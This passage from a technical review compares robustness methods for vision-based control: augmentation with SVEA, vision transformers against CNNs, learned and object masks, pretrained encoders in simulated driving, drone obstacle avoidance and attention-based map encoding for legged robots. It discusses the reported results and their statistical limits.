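$$L = \alpha\,[Q(s,a)-q]^2 + \beta\,[Q(\tau(s),a)-q]^2.$$

The constants α and β are usually both 0.5. The part of the network that chooses actions trains on unaltered images, but it shares an image encoder with the part that estimates value. That encoder has to produce features that lead to the same value for original and recoloured images.

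All of this assumes that the alteration doesn't change the right action. That is true when the floor under a walking robot changes colour, but it would not be in a game like Heist, where the agent has to match coloured keys to coloured locks.

### Was it the encoder or the augmentation?

Hansen and colleagues also replaced the 11-layer CNN in their agents with a small vision transformer (ViT) with roughly as many parameters. The ViT split each image into 144 patches and was not pretrained. They tested the agents on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that an agent controls from camera images. The table shows average returns for a walking robot, out of a possible 1,000, in the training scene and in scenes with random colours.

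| Training | CNN, training scene | CNN, new colours | ViT, training scene | ViT, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts only | 892 | 520 | 920 | 94 |
| Random convolution, targets altered too | 560 | 569 | 286 | 470 |
| Random convolution with SVEA | 833 | 760 | 918 | 877 |

When the training images were augmented only with small shifts, the ViT scored 426 points lower than the CNN in the new colours, although it did slightly better in the training scene. With strong augmentation using SVEA, the ViT scored 117 points higher than the CNN in the new colours. The change in augmentation raised the CNN's return there by 240 points and the ViT's by 783. Most of the ViT's robustness therefore came from the strong augmentation, and without it the ViT was much more fragile than the CNN.

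The ViT's final lead of 117 is also uncertain. The CNN's five runs had a standard deviation of 145, which makes the lead only about 1.7 times its standard error. The ViT also received slightly larger images than the CNN and trained on batches of 512 examples instead of 128, though for 300,000 frames instead of 500,000. Training the ViT took about six days on one graphics processor, compared with one day for the CNN.

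In a second set of tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach a red mark, follow a moving mark or push a cube onto one. The researchers changed the camera position, lighting, colours and background. These are the success rates in the changed scenes, in percent:

| Training | Encoder | Reach | Follow | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts only | CNN | 60 | 69 | 26 |
| Small shifts only | ViT | 14 | 16 | 5 |
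| SVEA | CNN | 89 | 96 | 48 |
| SVEA | ViT | 71 | 81 | 17 |

Here the CNN did better than the ViT in every comparison, with or without SVEA. In the pushing task with SVEA, the ViT succeeded more often than the CNN in the training scene (82% against 72%), but only about a third as often as the CNN did in the changed scenes. The walking robot's result in new colours therefore doesn't support a general claim that ViTs are more robust.

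The kind of augmentation mattered too. For the walking robot with a CNN, random convolution with SVEA raised the return in new colours from 520 to 760, but with a video playing in the background it lowered the return from 682 to 612. Blending in photographs instead raised it to 819. When a video replaced the floor as well as the background, blending raised the return only from 104 to 377. The benefit of robust training for the simulated cart-pole also depended on the kind of change.

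### Vision transformers in unchanged scenes

A ViT can also be slower to learn the task itself. *Evaluating Vision Transformer Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (Tao, Reda and van de Panne, 2022) compared a CNN trained with random cropping with a small ViT on six tasks from the same suite. It also tested ViTs given extra exercises during training, such as reconstructing hidden patches of an image. After 500,000 training steps, the CNN had the highest return in four tasks and a ViT with an extra exercise did in the other two. In a task where a two-legged robot runs, the CNN scored 837, the best ViT 552 and the plain ViT 480.

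Tao and colleagues did not alter the scenery, so their results concern learning speed and not robustness. The results do support the earlier worry about data. Training the ViT to tell altered copies of the same image from other images helped less than reconstruction did. Tao and colleagues suspect that the images an agent collects are too similar to one another for this training to work well.

Both studies date from when ViTs were new to reinforcement learning, and neither used pretraining. Weissenbacher and colleagues found a similar result on Procgen in 2024, where a plain ViT trained from scratch performed far worse than a small CNN.

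### Learning what to hide

Tang and colleagues' agent selects patches, while other methods dim individual pixels. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) puts a three-layer CNN in front of an ordinary agent. The CNN multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1. It learns these numbers only from the error in the agent's value estimates, without labels for which pixels matter, and adds 0.2% to the number of parameters.

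They ran the agent with and without the mask, and with and without augmentation by blended photographs. These are average returns over six control tasks, with videos replacing both floor and background:

| | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 175 | 183 |
| Augmentation | 481 | 664 |

The mask did almost nothing by itself but added 183 points when combined with augmentation. According to Grooten and colleagues, a background that never changes does no harm in training, so hiding it doesn't help the network. Once the background varies at random, it disturbs the value estimates, and hiding it reduces the error. By the same reasoning, training should do little to lower attention weights on scenery that has never caused errors.

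The mask's benefit varied by task. When the agent had to swing a ball into a cup, the mask raised the return from 327 to 758, which accounts for well over a third of the total gain. For the walking robot, the return fell slightly, from 526 to 504. Grooten and colleagues also tried the mask with a ViT encoder on two tasks, and it improved generalisation in both.

They then tested a real robot arm that had to move its camera towards a red dot on a screen. The agents trained with a plain screen and were tested with videos playing behind the dot. Near the end of an episode, the masked agent received a reward of 1.95 per step with the plain screen and 0.74 with videos, while SVEA received 1.18 and 0.47. The masked agent did better in both conditions, but it lost a similar share of its reward when the videos were added (62%, against 60% for SVEA). On this robot, the mask seems to have made the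 agent better at the task without making it proportionally more robust. Ordinary SAC, with neither mask nor augmentation, lost 77%.

### Attention shift

A policy's focus can also drift while it acts. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied this in Duckietown, a simulator of small self-driving cars. An agent was trained to follow a lane on one simple map and tested on nine others, with sharper bends or with lakes, trees and buildings beside the road.

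Their agent is a CNN and contains no attention layers. "Attention" here means a mask that a second network learns afterwards to explain the trained policy π. For each image s, the second network outputs a mask f(s) and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(f(s)\odot s)-\pi(s)\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert f(s)\rVert_1,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the policy's action the same on the masked image. The second makes the mask hide as much as possible. What remains visible should be what the policy uses.

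On the training map, the mask kept the white line at the edge of the road and the dashed yellow line in the middle. On two of the new maps, the car came to a left turn surrounded by grass and water, which it had never seen in training. Over several steps, the mask lost the white line and moved to the lake and the grass, and the car got stuck. Shi and colleagues call this attention shift. Because the car's actions affect what it sees next, one shift can lead to another, much as mistakes compound in imitation learning.

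A mask fitted afterwards is indirect evidence, since the masking network may work badly on unfamiliar images. However, the policy earned a higher return on nine of the ten maps when it drove using only the masked images instead of the full ones, so the background must have been harming its driving. The exception was one of the two maps that Shi and colleagues use to illustrate attention shift, where a mask that has moved to the lake would not help.

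They also fitted many masks to the same agent with different values of α, and measured how much of the lane markings each mask kept and how much of the background it removed. The product of the two measures explained between 50% and 76% of the variation in return on four maps, while the share of background removed explained less than 9% on its own. That makes sense, because a mask that hides everything removes the road along with the background. Among agents trained with three algorithms, the PPO agent drove best on every map, and its mask kept the least background. The SAC and TD3 agents also used the lane markings, but they used much of the scenery too. Three agents are too few to establish that relying on scenery caused the worse driving.

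A network with attention layers could have the same drift. The CarRacing agent that stopped for the cat is a clear example. The patches it selected were part of its own computation, so no one had to infer them afterwards.

### Showing the agent only objects

A designer can decide in advance what to hide from the agent, instead of having the agent learn it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) introduced OCCAM, which blacks out everything in an Atari image except the objects and passes the result to an ordinary CNN trained with PPO. The network has no attention layers, but the researchers describe the mask, which follows a fixed rule, as a form of hard attention.

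They tried several versions, including "object masks", which keep each object's appearance, and "binary masks", which replace each object with a plain white box and so remove its colour and shape too. The table gives typical scores on the original games and on altered versions that the agents had not trained on.

| Game | Raw pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, original | 96 | 97 | 99 |
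| Boxing, players recoloured | −2 | 77 | 96 |
| Freeway, original | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 23 | 22 | 33 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Riverraid, original | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 |
| Riverraid, new colours | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 |
| Riverraid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 |

New colours hardly affect agents that use binary masks, because these masks contain no colours. Object masks keep colours, and the agents that used them lost a fifth of their score in Boxing and a third in Freeway when the colours changed.

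Masked agents can still fail when a game's behaviour changes. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. Stopping all the cars at the edge of the screen makes the crossing trivial, but both masked agents in the table scored 0. They had apparently learned to time their moves to the traffic and had no useful response when it stopped.

Masks can make an agent less robust by hiding scenery that it doesn't need to see until that scenery changes. In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river, which the masks remove because it isn't an object. The masked agents still did well in the original game, since they could learn the river's course by playing it repeatedly. When the researchers straightened the river, these agents could not see the change and lost almost two thirds of their score, while the agent that saw raw pixels lost 15%.

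OCCAM helped with the Pong problem found by Delfosse and colleagues, in which agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. All the agents won the ordinary game 21 to 0. When the opponent stood still while the ball moved away from it, the pixel agent's score fell to −4, and an agent given a list of object properties fell to −21. The agent with object masks scored 20. Binary masks were less reliable, averaging 11 with a confidence interval from −2 to 20. Blüml and colleagues conclude that fixing this problem doesn't require a symbolic description of the game. They suggest that a CNN favours nearby objects, and the ball is next to the paddle when the agent hits it. But the pixel agent was also a CNN, so this preference can't be enough without the mask.

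The experiments took the objects' locations from OCAtari, a toolkit made for these games. A robot would need an object detector that keeps working when the lighting, colours and backgrounds change. Horsch and colleagues said that learned masks must also keep working under such changes.

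## Vision transformers in simulated driving and drone flight

The two main studies in this section train their controllers by imitation. One steers a car in a simulator built from real driving footage, and the other flies a small drone between obstacles. *Vision Transformers for End-to-End Vision-Based Quadrotor Obstacle Avoidance* (Bhattacharya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) uses imitation partly to keep reinforcement learning's exploration and extra settings from affecting the comparison between networks. All its networks learn from the same recordings, so it is easier to attribute a difference in results to the network. However, the results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where each network also has to find its own training data by acting.

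### Five factors and 96 combinations

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained networks to predict steering and throttle from a single camera image. They tested them in VISTA, a simulator that redraws recorded drives from the car's current position, so a policy that drifts sees what it would have seen from there. They describe each driving condition by five factors:

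- Scene: rural or urban.
- Season: spring, summer, autumn or winter.
- Weather: dry, rain or snow.
- Time: day or night.
- Other agents: cars or animals.

There are 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 possible combinations, though the simulator can't produce all of them. Mallak and Maalouf group the tests by how many factors differ from training. For a policy trained on rural roads in dry summer daylight with cars, a rural road at night is one change, an urban street at night is two, and an urban street at night with animals is three. The results show which changes a policy tolerates and how many at once, which they argue is more useful than a single robustness score.

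A run counts as a success if the policy drives for 200 steps without the simulator ending the run early. At 30 steps per second that is less than seven seconds, so a policy with a 99% success rate would still fail about once every 11 minutes.

### Attention compared with pretraining

The main comparison uses policies trained on 14 recorded drives in the rural summer condition just described. A fully connected network succeeded in 36.9% of runs in unseen conditions. The table gives success rates in percent for the other single-image policies.

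| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Mean, all unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| ViT | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| ViT on DINO features | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| ViT on CLIP features | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| ViT on BLIP-2 features | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 |

The CNN and the plain ViT both succeeded in every run in the training condition, so the ViT's advantage on unseen roads doesn't come from having learned the task better. The comparison is therefore less confounded than most on Procgen.

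In the last three rows, a large network pretrained on general image collections turns each patch of the camera image into a list of features. Its weights are frozen, so they do not change while a small ViT learns to drive from those features. DINO learned from images alone, CLIP learned to match images with text, and BLIP-2 connects an image encoder to a language model.

Replacing the CNN with a ViT added 16.8 percentage points, and giving the ViT pretrained features added another 26.8 to 31.3 points. Pretraining therefore helped more than attention, but the pretrained encoders also use self-attention. *See Less, Drive Better* (2026), a companion paper, points out that each patch's features already contain a weighted summary of the whole scene when the driving policy receives them. Mallak and Maalouf did not test a pretrained CNN, or a CNN policy that uses the frozen features, so their results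 can't show how much of the gain from pretraining depends on attention.

It is also unclear how much of the 16.8 points is due to attention. Mallak and Maalouf call the networks "comparably sized" but give no parameter counts, and the two did not use equal amounts of computing time. The ViT took 16.8 milliseconds per image, about 2.4 times as long as the CNN. An oversized final layer, which weakened the standard Procgen network, can be ruled out as an alternative explanation because this CNN averages its features over the whole image.

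Other evidence on frozen features is mixed. *FROST-Drive* (Dong, 2026) found that, on recorded drives chosen for their rare situations, a driving model with a frozen pretrained encoder clearly outperformed models whose encoders were retrained on driving data. However, *X-IL* (2025) reports that frozen CLIP encoders did poorly on most simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm, while CNNs retrained for the tasks did well. The paper suggests that the robot's images differ too much from CLIP's training images.

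### What the average hides

The BLIP-2 policy has the best average, but its scores in individual conditions range from 60.6% to 99.3%. These are some of them, all in summer except the one with snow:

| Condition | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Rural, dry, day, cars (training) | 100.0 |
| Rural, snow, day, cars (winter) | 99.1 |
| Rural, dry, night, cars | 92.1 |
| Urban, dry, day, cars | 60.6 |
| Urban, dry, day, animals | 63.6 |
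| Urban, rain, day, cars | 80.7 |
| Urban, dry, night, cars | 84.8 |
| Urban, dry, night, animals | 86.0 |

Snow makes almost no difference, but moving to an urban street in good weather lowers performance by 39 points. The average drop for that move across policies was about 31%, so pretrained features seem to give little protection against it.

Strangely, the policy does better on urban streets when it is also raining or dark. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting at night may make important edges stand out again. VISTA builds its scenes from recorded drives, so the night test may also follow an easier route than the daytime one, which would explain part of the difference in scores.

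The choice of conditions also affects the averages in the earlier table, where all three pretrained policies do better with three changes than with two. Mallak and Maalouf take this as a sign that changes don't simply add up, but BLIP-2's average could have risen without the policy becoming any more tolerant of changes. Its three-change average covers only three conditions, including a snowy rural road, where it scored 98.7%, but no urban street in dry daylight, where it does worst. Its two-change average covers seven conditions, one of which is such a street.

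### Which changes did the most damage

Mallak and Maalouf also averaged the drops over their policies, measuring each drop relative to the policy's score in its own training condition. The largest drops from the usual training condition came from moving to urban streets (31.2%) and from day to night (31.0%). Scores fell 15.2% when the season changed from summer to spring, 10.3% when animals replaced cars, 9.6% from summer to autumn, and 6.9% from dry weather to rain. The direction of a change can also matter, since scores fell 67.4% from night to day.

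Switching to an urban street at night caused a drop of 28.6%, slightly less than either change alone and far below the 62% or so expected if the drops were additive. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night caused a much larger drop of 81.0%, and adding animals raised this only to 82.6%.

The worst seasonal results may partly reflect how little training data the policies had, rather than the change of season. Changing only the season, from autumn to spring, lowered performance by 84.6%, but each autumn-trained policy in the study had learned from a single recorded drive, and each spring-trained one from five.

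### Sixteen frames and slow encoders

Giving the ViT the last 16 frames instead of one lowered its mean success in unseen conditions from 57.2% to 49.2%. A CNN with a recurrent layer and 16 frames scored 47.0%, better than the single-frame CNN but below the single-frame ViT.

When one factor changed, the 16-frame ViT's success rate fell only from 61.0% to 60.5%, while the single-frame ViT's fell from 100% to 63.3%. Mallak and Maalouf describe the 16-frame policies as more resilient to a first change, but the 16-frame ViT already failed in 39% of runs in its training condition and still scored lower than the single-frame ViT after the change. The five factors mostly alter what the camera records, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a history of images would help with a change in how the car responds.

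The pretrained encoders are slower. DINO takes about 40 milliseconds per image and CLIP about 67, while a camera at 30 frames per second captures an image every 33 milliseconds. BLIP-2 takes about 2.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Much of this delay probably comes from the feature extraction method described in *See Less, Drive Better*, which repeats a masked attention step for every patch. The BLIP-2 policy, the most robust in the study, is therefore far too slow to drive a real car in this form. The CLIP policy is much faster, and its success rate is only about two points lower.

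### More data and more varied data

The abstract says that increasing the training data from 5 to 14 recorded drives improved the ViT's robustness by 11.8 points. That figure compares a policy trained on 5 spring drives (45.4%) with one trained on 14 summer drives (57.2%), so the season changed too. A policy trained on 5 summer drives scored 52.4%, so the additional data accounts for about 4.8 points and the change of season for the other 7.0.

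That 4.8-point difference depended on how many factors were changed. The policy trained on 14 summer drives did slightly worse than the one trained on five when one factor was changed (63.3% against 65.5%), but much better when three were changed (49.4% against 36.3%).

Training on five drives in winter snow gave a similar overall score of 50.9%, but the score was 98.0% when only one factor changed. Mallak and Maalouf recommend winter training for cars that will face one change at a time. But if they tested this policy in the same set of conditions as the others, only one condition, which replaces cars with animals, differs from winter snow in a single factor, so the 98.0% may reflect one easy test.

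More varied training had clearer benefits. When the BLIP-2 policy, which already had strong pretrained features, also trained on rural roads at night, its success on urban streets in dry daylight rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, and its score in the original training condition fell by only 1.7 points. Adding those urban streets to the training data raised success in two conditions the policy still had not seen, from 63.6% to 87.5% on urban streets with animals and from 80.7% to 93.1% on urban streets in rain.

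### A drone that copies an expert

The drone study is older and smaller, but it reports the size of each network. Its expert is a program that is given the position and radius of every obstacle within 10 metres. The program lays out a grid of points ahead of the drone, rejects those the drone can't reach in a straight line without a collision, and steers towards the remaining point nearest the centre. The networks that copy it receive a single depth image, which gives the distance to whatever is in view, instead of the obstacle positions. They also receive the drone's orientation and forward speed, and they output a velocity.

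Bhattacharya and colleagues recorded 588 expert flights among floating spheres, which gave about 112,000 images. They trained five networks on these recordings:

- ConvNet, a small CNN.
- LSTMnet, a CNN followed by a type of recurrent layer called an LSTM.
- UNet+LSTM, which shrinks the image and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that preserve detail, before an LSTM.
- ViT, a vision transformer followed by fully connected layers.
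- ViT+LSTM, the same transformer with an LSTM before those layers.

They then flew each network through new arrangements of spheres and through simulated trees, which none of the networks had trained on. The table gives the percentage of flights without a collision at 3, 5 and 7 metres per second.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Spheres | Trees (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 0.24 | 63 / 54 / 36 | 100 / 63 / 42 |
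| LSTMnet | 2.95 | 45 / 9 / 9 | 90 / 63 / 63 |
| UNet+LSTM | 2.96 | 27 / 9 / 9 | 72 / 63 / 54 |
| ViT | 3.10 | 54 / 27 / 18 | 100 / 81 / 80 |
| ViT+LSTM | 3.56 | 72 / 45 / 36 | 100 / 80 / 70 |

Four of the networks are close in size, but ConvNet, the only listed CNN without memory, is about one-thirteenth the size of the ViT. Bhattacharya and colleagues also trained a much larger CNN, ResNet-18, which performed about as well as ConvNet, so size alone probably doesn't explain the ViT's lead in the trees.

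All five networks did better among the unseen trees than among the spheres at nearly every speed. The trees were smaller and more sparsely placed, so they were easier to avoid. The test therefore can't measure how much the unfamiliar shapes hurt each network, but it can show whether the networks' ranking changed. At 7 metres per second, ConvNet avoided all the spheres twice as often as the ViT did, but among the trees the ViT succeeded almost twice as often as ConvNet. This reversal is reasonable evidence that attention helped with the new shapes.

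This evidence is not strong, because each percentage comes from only about ten flights. If one network succeeded in eight flights out of ten and another in four, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The ViT's lead in the trees at 7 metres per second also shrinks from 38 points to 21 without the orientation and speed inputs, because ConvNet's score rises from 42% to 60% while the ViT's hardly changes.

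In another test, the drone had to fly through a window, which left few safe paths. Only the two networks with attention got through. Bhattacharya and colleagues also flew ViT+LSTM on a real drone at up to 7 metres per second without retraining the network, and the drone dodged obstacles and flew through gaps.

### Collisions, memory and a failed design

Bhattacharya and colleagues also counted collisions per flight, which distinguishes one scrape from a series of crashes. Collisions became more frequent with speed. Among the spheres, ViT+LSTM was the only network that consistently collided less often than the expert above 5 metres per second, and it had the lowest rate above about 6. In the trees, the two networks with attention had the lowest rates, and the ViT without memory collided less often than ViT+LSTM at 6 metres per second.

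A network can beat the expert it copies because the expert plans each step from scratch and gets stuck when it hits something and can find no free point to aim for. At 3 metres per second, the expert spent an average of 1.20 seconds in contact per obstacle, while none of the learned networks spent more than 0.30 seconds.

Adding the LSTM for memory raised the ViT's success among the spheres by 18 points at every speed in the table. In the trees, it made no difference at the two lower speeds and lowered success by 10 points, or about one flight, at the highest. The LSTM also made the ViT's commands less jerky and reduced the energy the drone needed. But memory did not help every network, since LSTMnet did far worse than ConvNet among the spheres. These and the driving results suggest that a history of observations is useful only if the network can learn from it reliably.

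The ViT in this study is a hybrid with two transformer stages, a convolution that combines their outputs, and fully connected layers that choose the velocity. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that a fully transformer-based network "performed poorly" and left it out of the comparison. Their results therefore support using attention to process the image in a network that also has other kinds of layers.

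### Later drone controllers

A more recent comparison also favours a hybrid. In *TransNav*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a drone controller that divides a map of laser-measured distances into 100 patches, processes each with a small CNN, and relates them by self-attention. It outputs 30 accelerations at a time but carries out only the first before planning again. With 60 fixed obstacles, it succeeded in all 20 simulated flights. A version that processed the whole map with one CNN succeeded in half, despite having almost three times as many parameters. When the researchers replaced the transformer with any of three other encoders, including ResNet-18, the drone could not navigate at all.

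The controller trained only among fixed obstacles, yet it succeeded in 80% of flights with ten fixed and ten moving ones. With 25 moving obstacles, success fell to 35%. The researchers wrote the drone's motion as simple equations and used gradients from those equations to adjust the network directly, without imitation or reinforcement learning. Training the same network with PPO was unstable, which they attribute to the large number of outputs. This attention network's success therefore doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, at least in this form.

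Drones trained by reinforcement learning have done well without attention. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a CNN with a recurrent layer, added a filter that corrects unsafe commands, and flew a drone through a forest at up to 7.5 metres per second. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) describes a policy trained on simple shapes that completed 20 real flights without a collision but had trouble backtracking in maze-like places. In *AirDreamer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a drone with a convolutional image encoder in scenes that included U-shaped traps. In a real test, it escaped from an unfamiliar C-shaped obstacle.

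Training on varied tracks can greatly improve how well a drone-racing policy generalises. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, found that policies trained on a single track had a success rate of 0.0% on unseen tracks. One such policy crashed when the researchers added a gate on the path it already flew, so it had apparently memorised a sequence of observations. They then trained a policy on many tracks at once, replacing each track when the policy stopped improving on it. This policy completed 69.8% of unseen tracks when it received exact positions, and 60.8% when it used images and a three-layer CNN. It was only 14.5% slower than the single-track policies on their own tracks. Adding a recurrent layer lowered a combined measure of success and speed by 13.4%.

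Pretraining can also help without attention. In *DeRep*, Jin and Shimada (2026) pretrained a CNN on about 1.15 million depth images of building interiors. The CNN learned to reconstruct each image and to map which nearby places a robot could reach. They then froze the CNN and trained drone policies on its features, some with PPO and others by imitation. "Reconstruction only" in the table is the same CNN pretrained without the mapping task. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

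| Encoder | Imitation, familiar obstacles | PPO, familiar obstacles | PPO, tilted obstacles | PPO, concave obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | 0.0 | 33.5 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Reconstruction only | 31.2 | 67.3 | 59.3 | 31.2 |
| Reachable places only | 37.5 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 56.2 |
| Both | 37.7 | 84.0 | 77.3 | 52.5 |

With PPO, pretraining on both tasks added 50 points or more in every column, a larger gain than the driving policies got from pretrained features. With concave obstacles, which often require a detour, the two encoders that had learned about reachable places did much better than the one that had only learned to reconstruct images.

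Results from imitation may not fully apply to reinforcement learning. In the table, the last two encoders were almost tied under imitation, but with PPO one was 15 points ahead on familiar obstacles. Jin and Shimada attribute the low imitation scores partly to compounding errors and partly to an expert that had a full map and a wider view than the drone. The training method could also change how a ViT compares with a CNN, but none of these reinforcement-learning studies compares the two.

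## Legged robots on terrain they had not trained on

A robot crossing stepping stones has to place every foot on a surface perhaps 20 centimetres wide, and a single miss can end the run. One established control method uses a planner to compute footholds from a map of the ground and equations for the robot's motion. It is precise but can fail when the map is wrong or a foot slips. The other, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, copes better with slips, but trial and error seldom finds a safe way across stepping stones, and policies that do learn one tend to overfit to the terrain they trained on.

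In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the two strengths by building attention into a learned controller. They trained it in simulation with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and ran it on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal-D and the humanoid GR-1. The driving and drone studies that compared attention with CNNs trained their controllers without reinforcement learning, so this study is a more direct test of whether attention makes reinforcement-learning controllers more robust.

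### From a height map to joint commands

The network receives two kinds of input. One is a height map, a grid of points on the ground around the robot, 26 by 16 for ANYmal-D. The other is the state of the robot's body, including its velocity, tilt, joint angles and last action, along with the velocity that the operator has commanded. The network computes an action as follows:

1. A CNN with two layers processes the heights. It does not shrink the map, so each of the 416 points gets its own 61 features, which describe the ground up to four points away in every direction.
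2. The network adds the point's three coordinates, measured from the robot's body. Each point now has 64 numbers, from which attention computes its key and value.
3. A single layer turns the body state into another 64 numbers, which provide the query.
4. Cross-attention compares the query with every key and returns a weighted average of the values. Sixteen heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights, and together they return 64 numbers.
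5. A fully connected network turns this summary into a target position for each joint.

With only one query, each head computes 416 weights. Self-attention among all the points would need 416 × 416, or about 173,000.

The robot receives a reward for moving at the commanded velocity and a large penalty if it tips over or its torso hits the ground, but no direct instruction about where to step. Whether it falls depends heavily on the ground where its next foot lands and hardly at all on ground it will never touch. Where that foot can land depends on which leg is in the air, how fast the body is moving and where the operator wants it to go, and the query contains all of this information. Training can therefore raise the reward by making the query match the keys of solid ground within reach of the next foot.

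The weights do seem to work this way. In He and colleagues' visualisations, the largest weights lie around the next foothold. When the operator tells a robot on a beam to turn, the weights stay on the beam instead of moving to the ground beside it. These examples don't measure how often a foot lands where the weights were largest. But a misleading cue like the billboard in the braking example is less likely here, because the training simulator places the stepping stones at random and little besides the shape of the ground predicts where a foot will hold.

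### Two training stages and two meanings of "unseen"

In the first stage, the simulated ANYmal-D trained with a perfect height map on six kinds of terrain: stairs, pits, rough ground, pallets, gaps and square stepping stones. In the second stage, He and colleagues added noise and drift to the map and introduced six harder terrains, including five-sided stones, rings and beams as narrow as 15 centimetres. The two stages took six days in total on one graphics processor, with 4,096 simulated robots training at once.

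What counts as "unseen" in the paper therefore depends on the training stage. The five-sided stones are unseen for a controller that has finished only the first stage. The second stage adds them to the training distribution, so after that "unseen" applies only to new places, such as a simulated obstacle course taken from an earlier study. Both robots crossed that course in every run, despite disturbances and an imperfect map.

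The order of training mattered too. Of the three controllers compared, the one trained on all twelve terrains from the start, always with a perfect map, had the lowest success rates, even when tested with a perfect map. Another, trained with a noisy map from the start, learned stairs and pits well but did worse on stones and beams. All three used the same attention network, so the network alone didn't ensure success.

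On hardware, ANYmal-D built its height map on board while it walked over stepping stones and loose debris. GR-1 crossed a row of uneven stones 19 centimetres wide, and once recovered by switching feet in mid-air when there was no room for the next step. However, GR-1's map came from a prepared 3D model of the course and a motion-capture system that tracked the robot's position, so its real-world runs tested its walking but not its perception.

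### Two rivals and why they failed

He and colleagues compared their attention controller for the ANYmal-D robot with two earlier controllers in simulation. A run counted as a success if the robot walked off the edge of the terrain before time ran out. The attention controller's success rate was 26.5% higher than that of DTC, a hybrid in which a planner chooses footholds and a learned policy follows them, and 77.3% higher than that of a controller that used reinforcement learning alone.

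The comparison used training terrains, so these margins don't measure generalisation. They also provide little evidence about attention. DTC succeeded in fewer than 20% of runs on narrow beams and on both sizes of square stepping stone, mainly because its planner treats any surface below a minimum size as unusable. The planner then directs the learned policy towards footholds that the robot can't reach. The other baseline had overfitted to square stones and failed elsewhere. It used a plain fully connected network, but it had also been trained to reach a goal instead of following a velocity command.

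### What the ablation held fixed

The ablation is better evidence, because it kept the robot and the task the same and changed only how the network processes the map. He and colleagues tried three alternatives:

- A transformer encoder, in which a CNN first processes the map and self-attention then relates the result to the body state.
- A vision transformer (ViT) with 104 patches of two by two points.
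- A downsampled map, in which the CNN shrinks the grid from 416 points to 96 before the rest of the network uses it.

All the networks trained on the first-stage terrains. The point-by-point design progressed to harder versions of those terrains than the others and had a higher success rate overall. Its lead was largest on terrains that none of the networks had trained on. The paper plots these results but doesn't give numerical success rates.

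How a network applies attention evidently matters a great deal, probably because each key in the winning design depends only on a small neighbourhood of the map. A new arrangement of stones still consists mostly of familiar edges and flat tops, so most keys resemble those seen in training. Self-attention mixes information from the whole map into every point, so an unfamiliar arrangement can change every key. Horsch and colleagues made a similar argument for masks that depend on only two tokens. Resolution may also matter, since merging neighbouring points blurs the edges of a stone only 12 centimetres wide.

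However, the other designs also used attention, so the ablation shows that one way of using it is better than others, but not that the controller needs it. A useful control would have kept the same CNN and replaced the attention layer with a simple average or a fully connected layer. The point-by-point design also learned the training terrains better than the other designs did, which may explain part of its lead on the new ones.

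### A successor that summarises the whole map

In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) came closer to that missing comparison. They retrained the 2025 encoder in a new framework, where the robot has to reach a goal and may climb and jump on the way. They compared it with a new encoder called AME-2 and with an alternative to attention, a mixture of experts, which blends the outputs of several networks.

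AME-2 keeps the point-by-point attention but adds a summary of the whole map. A small network processes each point's features, and the encoder takes the largest value of each feature across the map. The query is formed from this summary and the body state, and the summary also goes directly to the network that chooses the action.

Zhang and colleagues trained all three on simple terrains, grouped as dense, climbing and sparse, and tested them on four new terrains. The table shows success rates in percent for a simulated ANYmal-D with an accurate map.

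| Terrain | 2025 attention encoder | Mixture of experts | AME-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: dense | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.9 |
| Training: climbing | 95.7 | 96.7 | 96.0 |
| Training: sparse | 95.5 | 90.5 | 95.2 |
| New: irregular stones | 99.2 | 52.9 | 96.8 |
| New: stones, pallets and a high platform | 29.2 | 55.3 | 93.8 |
| New: obstacle course | 32.2 | 41.0 | 99.7 |
| New: rubble | 44.1 | 30.8 | 90.6 |
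| New: average | 51.2 | 45.0 | 95.2 |

All three networks succeeded in at least 90% of runs on every group of training terrains, so the differences on new terrain can't be because one of them failed to learn the task. The 2025 encoder beat the mixture of experts by 46 points on irregular stones, which supports using attention for precise foot placement. But it did worse than the mixture of experts on two of the three terrains that mixed different kinds of obstacle, and its average lead was only 6 points.

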